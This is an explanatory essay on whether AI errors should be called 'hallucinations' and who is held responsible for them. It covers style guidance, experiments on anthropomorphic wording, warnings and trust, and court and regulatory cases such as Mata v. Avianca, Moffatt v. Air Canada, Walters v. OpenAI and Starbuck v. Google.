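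The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, told journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). But the generative AI entry in the AP Stylebook's *AI* guide permits "hallucination" if the journalist describes it as a problem with the technology "that produces falsehoods or inaccurate or illogical information". According to the entry, some people in the field prefer "confabulation", or simpler terms that make no comparison with mental illness.

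In August 2026, someone on Bluesky asked AP to ban the word from news reports about AI, calling it inaccurate and "industry-friendly". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that AP did not seem ready to change its position but seemed open to revisiting it. AP does sometimes discourage popular AI terms. The Stylebook edition published in May 2026 advises journalists to use "vibe coding", slang for programming with AI tools, only in quotations (Roush, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, 2026).

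AP's position became harder to defend in September, when it posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and repeated its advice against giving them human characteristics. Hallucinating and confabulating are both things people do, so a strict reading of this advice would rule out "hallucination" and "confabulation" alike.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* that the post annoyed several people who work at AI companies. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs clearly think and understand, since they can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Even if Ball is right, his argument doesn't answer the psychiatric objection to "hallucination", because that objection is about perception, and a system can prove a theorem without perceiving anything.

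Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an argument that better supports using the word. Shevlin noted that an AP film review had described a fictional robot as mourning and loving, and argued that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. On this view, a style guide should be able to distinguish using a word from believing what it implies. The comparison is imperfect because filmgoers know the robot is fictional, while many chatbot users are unsure what the software can do.

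AP also advised journalists to explain instead what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). For a single incident, this works better than any of the proposed nouns. "The chatbot cited a court case that does not exist" describes the error without comparing the software to a person. A benchmark or a chapter of a system card still needs a noun, because it has to group thousands of such incidents under one heading.

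## Does the wording change what people expect and whom they blame?

The sentence "The chatbot cited a court case that does not exist" avoids the word "hallucination", but its subject is still the chatbot, and it doesn't mention the company that built it. Critics of *anthropomorphic language*, wording that attributes human abilities or experiences to a machine, think that such choices affect whom people blame. In an article for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that calling a fabrication a hallucination "subtly shifts the blame to the non-sentient AI" and lets developers and companies escape responsibility, because it makes a predictable failure of a product's design look like a charming human quirk.

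The word "hallucination" can shift blame from the company to the chatbot in this way only if it leads readers to imagine that the chatbot has a mind, blame that mind, and blame the company less as a result. Any of these steps could fail. Readers who know "hallucination" only as a technical term may not imagine a mind, and those who do blame the chatbot may blame the company just as much, as people often do with a careless employee and the firm that failed to supervise them. Marwala offers no data, and one of the article's suggested replacements, "model confabulation", also attributes the error to the model.

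### "Dr. A.I."

Grammar can affect how much people blame another person, which is a good reason to take the idea seriously. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read about a Mrs Smith who sets fire to a tablecloth while reaching for a napkin. Some read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Other researchers later repeated the experiment and got the same result.

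Petersen and Almor tried something similar with AI. They gave 122 students a short story in which a language model called "Dr. A.I." gives dangerous health advice and many patients end up in hospital. One version presented the AI grammatically as the doer of the action, and the other presented it as an instrument. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. On average they gave the company 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43.

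These averages did not differ between the two versions. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are not very informative here because the ratings clustered. For the AI, the most common ratings were the bottom, middle and top of the scale. They therefore used ordinal models, which use the order of the ratings but not the distances between them, and let the effect of the wording vary with the students' self-reported experience of AI. In this analysis, students who read the agent version held the company less responsible (*z* = −2.01). Students with little experience of AI also held the AI more responsible in that version, but more experienced students did not.

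The result for the company is fragile. Its *z* value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is −2.01, just past the conventional threshold for significance of 1.96 in either direction. The paper gives the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance as 0.036, but a *z* of −2.01 corresponds to about 0.044. That is weak evidence from a study that tested several effects on three sets of ratings. The researchers also excluded 35 of their 157 recruits for not finishing or for misremembering the story. The exclusions seem reasonable, but a few different decisions could have made the result non-significant.

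The sample was also small, with about 60 students per version. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (about 12 points in the company's rating) and would often miss a smaller one. Petersen and Almor did not calculate a sample size in advance. They defend theirs by showing that their estimate of the effect's size had stopped changing as they added students. But one more student hardly changes any estimate based on 120, accurate or not, and they ran this check on the ratings of the AI, not the company.

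The signs of the estimates also seem to conflict with the paper's claim that the wording affected the company's rating more among students experienced with AI. The estimate for the wording is negative and the estimate for its interaction with experience is positive, which normally means that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. If the negative estimate means that the agent version lowered the company's rating, as the paper says, the effect was clearest among students with little experience and shrank or reversed among the others. A reversal would help explain why the averages did not differ, but it would not support a general claim that such wording protects companies.

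### A larger experiment

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles, either about language models or about systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited each set into an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. In the anthropomorphic version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain one nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

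Before and after reading, participants judged six short cases, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. The researchers compared how much the rankings changed in each group.

They report the results as *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers thought plausible. They treat values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

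| Responsibility of | Bayes factor for no effect, language-model articles | Bayes factor for no effect, both technologies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 2.64 (inconclusive) | 6.67 |
| The developer or deployer | 4.91 | 6.36 |
| The AI system | 2.82 (inconclusive) | 7.32 |

The survey covered 13 outcomes, including fears of losing control of AI and of losing jobs to it. The pooled data favoured no effect on 12 of them and were inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

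These figures depend partly on how large an effect the researchers expected. When they halved the expected size, the factor for developers in the language-model articles fell from 4.91 to 2.60, an inconclusive value. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

To check that a single reading session can change people's views, Hou and colleagues also gave 97 of the participants articles about the dangers of AI, including one in which Geoffrey Hinton warns about the technology. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37).

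This comparison is less helpful on blame. Even the alarming articles did not change how people ranked the responsibility of users and developers, and the result for the AI system was inconclusive. Nothing in the experiment moved the rankings, so it is hard to know whether people's views on blame are stable or the measure is insensitive. A ranking can easily miss a small change, because someone who comes to blame the developer a little less, but still more than the AI, gives the same answer as before.

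The two experiments also tested different things. Petersen and Almor varied the description of the harmful event, while Hou and colleagues varied the wording of general articles and then described the events identically to everyone. A news report that a chatbot "hallucinated" a court case is closer to the first experiment. Both results could be right if wording affects how people judge the event it describes but not how they judge other events.

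The events in a story seem to influence blame more than either kind of wording does. Participants in the larger study tended to rank the user as most responsible, because many of the cases involved a user who passed on an AI's output without checking it. The students who read about "Dr. A.I." gave the patients the lowest ratings.

Neither experiment can show the effect of reading anthropomorphic headlines for years. Nearly nine in ten participants in the larger study had already used a chatbot, and they had presumably seen plenty of anthropomorphic language before they read a few pages without it. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up over time, or matter because so many people read about AI.

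### Trust in products

Critics also fear that anthropomorphic language makes people trust software too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems, and described one product in each pair in anthropomorphic language and the other without it. They randomized which product got the anthropomorphic description so that a preference for one product would not distort the result. Participants said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which they thought would give better output, or both.

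When people chose for themselves, they picked the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers, Emily Bender, is a prominent critic of anthropomorphic language, so the result is unlikely to reflect a wish to defend it.

People did prefer the anthropomorphic descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. With the legal systems, they preferred the anthropomorphic description of a product called JurisDecide but the plain description of one called Judy. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few of these preferences may be due to chance. Participants also had to choose one of the two products, and some explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less harm.

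The plain descriptions caused their own problem because some participants didn't recognise the technology they described. One description replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and a participant trusted that product more than "any AI" without realising that it was one. Another participant chose a product because it "doesn't use neural networks", although only the description had changed. Anyone who wants to replace "hallucination" should check for the same problem. If a company admits to "ungrounded output", the term may be more accurate, but customers who don't know it means false or unsupported answers learn less than they would from the familiar word.

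### How to test the word itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the word "hallucination". The language-model articles that Hou and colleagues used do not contain it, and the story about "Dr. A.I." varied the grammar. The distinction between word and grammar matters because a writer can change either one without the other. For example, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" makes the chatbot the subject but attributes no experience to it. A suitable experiment would describe one event in four ways, varying the word and the grammar independently.

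| | Chatbot as subject | Company as subject |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | The pharmacy's chatbot gave a customer a hallucinated dose | The pharmacy gave a customer a hallucinated dose from its chatbot |
| Without it | The pharmacy's chatbot gave a customer a wrong dose | The pharmacy gave a customer a wrong dose from its chatbot |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the word, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the grammar. A headline such as "Chatbot hallucinates dose" changes both, so comparing only such headlines with plain ones would not show which change mattered.

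Participants should rate the pharmacy, the model's developer, the chatbot and the customer separately, so that they can blame more than one party without blaming another less. The researchers should also ask whether the company could have prevented the error, whether a newer model would repeat it, and whether the participant would check the next answer. The experiment would need about 390 people per row to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. It should use several events, since a result about one pharmacy might depend on the details of that story.

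The word might even increase the blame companies receive. "Hallucinated" sounds more alarming than "wrong", and a reader might well think that a pharmacy should not use software that hallucinates to give medical advice. The argument that the word protects companies depends on people finding it endearing, which an experiment could test.

### What warnings do

A warning differs from a name for an error because it tells people in advance that an answer may be wrong. It may or may not use the word "hallucination". In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

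The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for correct answers to general questions, and then for two false versions of each answer. In their example, the color is "white" in the correct answer, "pale violet hue" in the mildly false version, and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the grossly false one, which also includes a claim that space agencies have kept this secret. Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5, and about half of them saw the warning with every answer.

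| Type of answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Mildly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more doubtful of false answers but not of correct ones, which is encouraging because a warning that made people doubt everything would be of little use. But the effect was small. People recognised 25% of the mildly false answers as inaccurate without the warning and 32% with it. Even with the warning, they missed about two thirds of these answers, which sound plausible and so most resemble real hallucinations. The warning led people to "dislike" false answers more, but it didn't change how often they "liked" or shared them.

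The experiment made the warning more likely to have an effect, because the warning appeared with every answer and the participants' task was to judge accuracy. People who use a chatbot to plan a trip or write a report are focused on that task instead, and can easily ignore a small notice at the bottom of the screen.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI to get something done. They were mainly interested in chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a shop's customer service assistant, but found few studies of these and relied mostly on studies of similar situations. They define hallucination by faithfulness, so a shop's chatbot that misstates the returns policy is hallucinating.

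Their main conclusion is that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. In another study, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

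More specific help seems to work better. In a study of three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. Citing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish three things that a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their table measured whether people acted on an answer, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each failure needs a different remedy. A more prominent notice might help people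 who ignored the first one, but not people who checked and missed the error.

Organisations that advertise an assistant as reliable can also undermine their own warnings that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the advertising can suppress the doubt these warnings are meant to create.

### What experience does

People also learn what to expect by catching a chatbot in an error. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and similar systems. Of those who used such systems, 82% already knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered them.

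Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing it altogether. Many of the comments support this. One participant trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Still, 31% of respondents said that hallucinations had caused a large loss of trust in the models, and 20% reported a small loss. The other 49% reported no change.

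The survey itself caused some of the loss of trust, because it included an example of a hallucination and a few people seem to have learned about the problem from it. One person, who had been using ChatGPT to summarise texts and was now thinking of giving it up, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." This is an anecdote, but it suggests that one concrete example can affect people more than a general notice they have seen many times.

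The survey used the word "hallucinations" throughout, so its results can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the errors. The answers about checking may also overstate how careful most users are. About 38% of participants said they always verified the model's output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. But some of those who claimed to check everything also said they relied on the model's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27% of German users verified AI output. They recruited their own participants through a university, LinkedIn and emails, which may have attracted unusually careful users.

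### When a chatbot says sorry

Chatbots often apologise when a user points out an error, and an apology is more humanlike than the wording a journalist is likely to use about them. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three errors. In one, a user asks for a reference on mindfulness and finds that the article the chatbot cites does not exist. In the others, the chatbot gets a reservation time wrong and suggests nursing or teaching to a woman interested in problem solving.

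The three apologies were a plain "I'm sorry", an empathic one that focused on the harm to Alice, and one that explained how the error happened. People generally preferred the explanation, but in the case about gender bias they preferred the empathic apology. They had no clear preference for the invented reference, though they considered the error serious. Ashktorab and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty among users.

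The study measured which apology people liked and did not measure whom they blamed, but its materials show how an apology could shift blame. In the case about bias, the explanatory apology refers to "my biased assumption" and to stereotypes "present in my training set". This wording presents the assumption as the chatbot's own and does not mention the company that chose the training data. A future experiment could ask people to rate the responsibility of the chatbot and the company after reading "I'm sorry, I made up that reference" and after reading "This company's software produced a reference that does not exist".

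## Who answers for the error?

A chatbot can't pay compensation, so when somebody suffers a loss because of a false answer, a court has to look to the person who used the answer, the business that offered the chatbot to its customers (the *deployer*) or the company that developed the model. Judges have mostly applied long-standing rules on professional duty, negligence and defamation, and have rarely needed a definition of "hallucination".

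### Lawyers who cite invented cases

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. He called the decisions "non-existent" and "fake", but saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for citing the cases without checking them and for standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed.

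Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, and calls that expectation naive. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. In about May 2025 it listed 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

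Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation. A mere accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. The count includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. The total is not a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI over the same period. Some of the growth probably comes from wider use of AI tools, and some from judges and opponents who have learned to look for hallucinated content.

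Judges have also become less patient. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were "fabricated". The court awarded nothing to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

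In Delaware, *Dorsey v. Jones* (Wright, 2025) required confirmation that a person had reviewed any AI-written text in a filing for accuracy and completeness. The reviewer must confirm that each citation is accurate and that the cited authority supports the point it is cited for. The second check covers the misgrounded citations that Magesh and Surani found in legal research tools.

Wright also defines "AI hallucination" in a footnote, using a passage that another court had taken from an IBM web page. The passage says the model "perceives patterns or objects that are nonexistent or imperceptible to human observers". This is an odd way to describe a made-up citation, since the model wasn't looking at anything, and it is what the psychiatrists objected to. The definition does little harm here because the duty to review applies to all the text, whatever caused a mistake in it.

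The word "hallucinated" has one legitimate use in these cases, which is to tell the reader that the lawyer did not invent the citation on purpose. Deliberate invention would be a fraud on the court, and "fabricated" does not rule it out. But the explanation did not excuse the lawyer in any of these rulings, because lawyers must read a case before citing it, wherever the citation came from.

### A refund that Air Canada had not offered

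A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about its fares has less reason to check the answer than a lawyer does. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after booking. Air Canada's policy did not allow this for trips already taken, and the airline refused him the refund.

Moffatt took a claim of negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. As the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) explains, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but argued that the correct information was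 elsewhere on its website.

The airline also argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal answered that the chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (Foster & Company, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*).

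This case may not have involved AI hallucination, though people often cite it as an example. Lenczner Slaght notes that apparently neither side gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had programmed it. It could have been a simple program repeating an error that an employee had typed in. This made no difference to the tribunal, because the false statement was on the airline's site and a customer had reasonably believed it. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but a business that wants to blame its chatbot would need a stronger argument than Air Canada's.

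### What the warnings did for OpenAI

Claims against developers are harder to win, and the leading American decision so far favoured the developer. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in, but when given a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open it. After further attempts it produced a summary in which Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host who was never the treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

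Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) let the case continue in a few lines that gave no reasons. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out. The warnings about false output mattered to a different degree in each.

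| Ground | What the warnings contributed | What else the judge relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The output did not state "actual facts" about Walters | A reader who had seen them would expect mistakes | ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge had a cutoff date; Riehl knew from experience that it made things up |
| OpenAI was not at fault | They were part of the care that OpenAI had taken | Unchallenged expert evidence of its efforts to reduce errors; no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done instead |
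| Walters could not recover damages | Nothing | Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and had never asked for a correction |

Any one of these grounds was enough for OpenAI to win, so it would have won without the warnings. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. On the first ground, Goldman points out that if a warning is enough to stop a false statement from being defamatory, every developer can defeat lawsuits of this kind by printing one.

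The first ground is also the most debatable. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Monroe (2025), writing for Walters, quotes Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Monroe says Riehl learned that it was false only after asking the foundation's founder. Cason concluded that a reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". On that reasoning, Riehl's care in checking the story helped OpenAI, and Walters might have had a better case if a careless journalist had believed it.

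The warning under ChatGPT's text box at the time was that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Nahar and colleagues tested an almost identical warning, and their participants still missed about two thirds of the mildly false answers. Cason was considering an experienced user who had also received more specific signals, such as the message about the link, so it would be a mistake to infer that the general warning alone makes an ordinary reader treat an answer as fiction.

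According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had suggested more broadly that output from a probabilistic system can never really count as a statement of fact. If a court accepted this argument, it would protect developers from defamation claims whether or not anybody read the warning. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with how people use these products and with the report of OpenAI's own expert, which Monroe cites as evidence that the company offers ChatGPT as a research tool.

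### A warning or an admission?

When a developer tells users that its models hallucinate, it gives them a reason to check the answers. The warning also shows that the developer knew its models would make false statements. Monroe based much of Walters's case on that knowledge, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". Monroe also quoted Sam Altman, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

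Walters needed this argument because Cason treated him as a public figure. Under American law, a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason held that knowing a system makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular output is probably false, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this about the output on Walters. She also rejected the argument under the easier test of negligence, because treating the mere release of a fallible model as negligent would make a developer strictly liable for every mistaken output, however much care it took.

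That seems right but incomplete. A taxi company knows that some of its cars will crash, and this doesn't make it negligent each time one does. But because it can foresee crashes, it has to take reasonable precautions against them. The two readings of the admission are therefore compatible. The warning is one precaution, and having made the admission, the developer has to consider others.

Walters lost on negligence largely because he offered no evidence of what those other precautions might be. A claimant today would have more evidence, such as the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026, which removed most of the wrong answers from three of four models. OpenAI could reply that the check requires more computation and loses some correct answers, and a court would have to weigh that against the harm. At least the argument would then be about precautions rather than whether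 the company had ever admitted that its models make mistakes.

The word "hallucination" probably helped OpenAI in this case. It made the falsehood look like a known, industry-wide problem, against which a judge could measure the company's efforts. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, says it showed that the company "leads the industry in efforts to reduce the risks of hallucinations". Goldman notes that a market leader more or less sets the standard for such efforts, and that smaller developers may be unable to meet it.

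A defamation court can ask whether a warning changed how the reader understood a sentence, but if the claim is that a product was defective, the question is whether the warning was good enough to prevent the harm. Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a suit in San Francisco that may depend on this. An expert quoted there says a court would compare the alleged defect with the effect a fix would have on the product, and would ask whether the plaintiff had used the product properly and whether the warnings were sufficient. A dozen-word warning that is the same for recipes and legal advice may not be sufficient.

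### After the company has been told

Later claimants have tried to supply the evidence Walters lacked, that the developer knew about the particular falsehoods. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, including that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of rape. In the complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he calls them "radioactive lies", which implies that somebody knew the truth, as he has to prove. Dataconomy reports that Google blamed his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", a phrase that presents the statements as accidents caused by the user.

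In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the decision doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong. Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the court didn't decide OpenAI's broader argument.

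Google relied on its warnings and on *Walters*. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet, because the court had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after the evidence was submitted. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so whether Riehl believed it would matter less there.

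Starbuck's best evidence may be his letters. He says he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, then sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements date from 14 August to 17 October. Adams held that the letters could support a finding of actual malice if they identified the false statements and reached the people responsible, and those people then did nothing. The August statements are weaker evidence of this because they began only two days after the second letter. By the start of October, Google had had that letter for about seven weeks.

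Other evidence in the complaint is much less reliable. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he could hardly accuse the system of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe it. Adams let the first allegation stand because it was at least possible that the system tracked which users it gave information to, and the second because it was possible that the system could examine its own programming. Both possibilities are technically very unlikely. A chatbot normally has no access to records of other people's conversations, and a precise figure that it can't have looked up is a typical hallucination. Google's records should settle the matter when the two sides exchange evidence.

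The actual malice rule also requires a plaintiff to show the state of mind of the particular people responsible for a publication. That made sense for a newspaper, where somebody approved each page. OpenAI conceded in *Walters* that people could not feasibly review every output, and Monroe complained that this would let a company escape liability by removing people from the process. Adams noted that hardly any case law addresses how the rule applies to AI, and did not rule out that the state of mind of Google's legal department could count.

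James Keene's case in Illinois raises the same issue. Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One overview cited Wikipedia, which he says did not contain the claim. If so, the overview would be a hallucination by both tests, since it was unfaithful to its source as well as false. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He now alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. He has not yet had to prove his allegations.

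Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, ended without a ruling. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped it, while Dataconomy describes the outcome as a settlement. A Munich court has gone further than the American ones, holding Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google is challenging the decision. It both develops and deploys AI Overviews, so it cannot blame another company for the error.

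### Regulators and the meaning of a rate

Regulators can act before anyone suffers a loss. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general considered this probably inaccurate and misleading. In a September 2024 settlement, the company agreed that if it advertises such a measure, it will disclose what the measure means and how it was calculated. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

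The advertised figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as severe and whether the total is claims or summaries. If it was one in 100,000 claims, and a summary contains 20 claims, as many as one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe hallucination. The figure is also hard to establish. Even a tester who found no severe hallucinations would have to check about 300,000 items to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

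In this case, using the word hurt Pieces. A hallucination rate sounds like a measurement, so the attorney general could ask how the company had measured it, whereas a hospital might dismiss "highly accurate" as ordinary advertising.

European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it. In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. The false story included correct details about his family and home town. By the time noyb filed, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false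 data might remain in the model.

A warning is less useful to a developer here than in *Walters*. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about possible errors helps them but is not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The principle concerns the data, so it makes no difference whether a reader believed the answer or whether the company calls it a hallucination. Having the model decline to answer would solve much of the problem.

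Legislators have so far been more interested in telling people that an answer came from software than in warning them that it may be false. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and laws in California and New York require similar disclosures for simulated personas. The AI Act comes closer to such a warning in its rules for high-risk systems, whose developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured accuracy. This requirement resembles the Texas settlement and raises the same questions about definitions and denominators.

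### Who is in a position to check?

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns lawmakers that humanlike wording can make it unclear who is responsible. It criticizes the term "hallucinations" for grouping together very different problems, such as missing source material, unclear prompts and plausible text that nobody has verified. This matters for liability because different people can address these problems. A deployer can supply the missing document and a user can clarify the prompt, but it is mainly the developer who can change how readily the model guesses. Brookings recommends that laws name developers, deployers and operators instead of referring to what "AI" does.

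The court cases give little support to the fear that the word "hallucination" itself shifts blame to the machine. Air Canada came closest to blaming the chatbot, and it lost. Google used "hallucinations" to try to blame the user.

There is a good argument for making users check answers, at least when they are professionals, because they know what they will do with the answer and a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the *Walters* ruling partly on these grounds. It argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify what they publish, since a newspaper that printed the false story would be easier to sue than OpenAI. The argument for making users check is weaker for ordinary users, who may have asked the chatbot because they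 couldn't judge the answer themselves.

Deployers are well placed to check answers about their own business. Air Canada had the correct policy and could have tested its chatbot against it, while Moffatt could only have compared two parts of the same website and guessed which was right. A small company that buys access to a model can't change how the model works, but it can test the model on common questions, limit what the model answers, and bargain with the developer over who pays for mistakes.

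Developers can't review every answer in advance or know how people will use it. But they have the best information about how often the model fails, and improving the model protects all its users. A duty to prevent every error would give developers a reason to make the model decline most questions about people. A duty to act on specific complaints would be much narrower, but even this may be difficult, because the model can repeat a false claim in different words, and blocking a person's name also blocks true statements about them.

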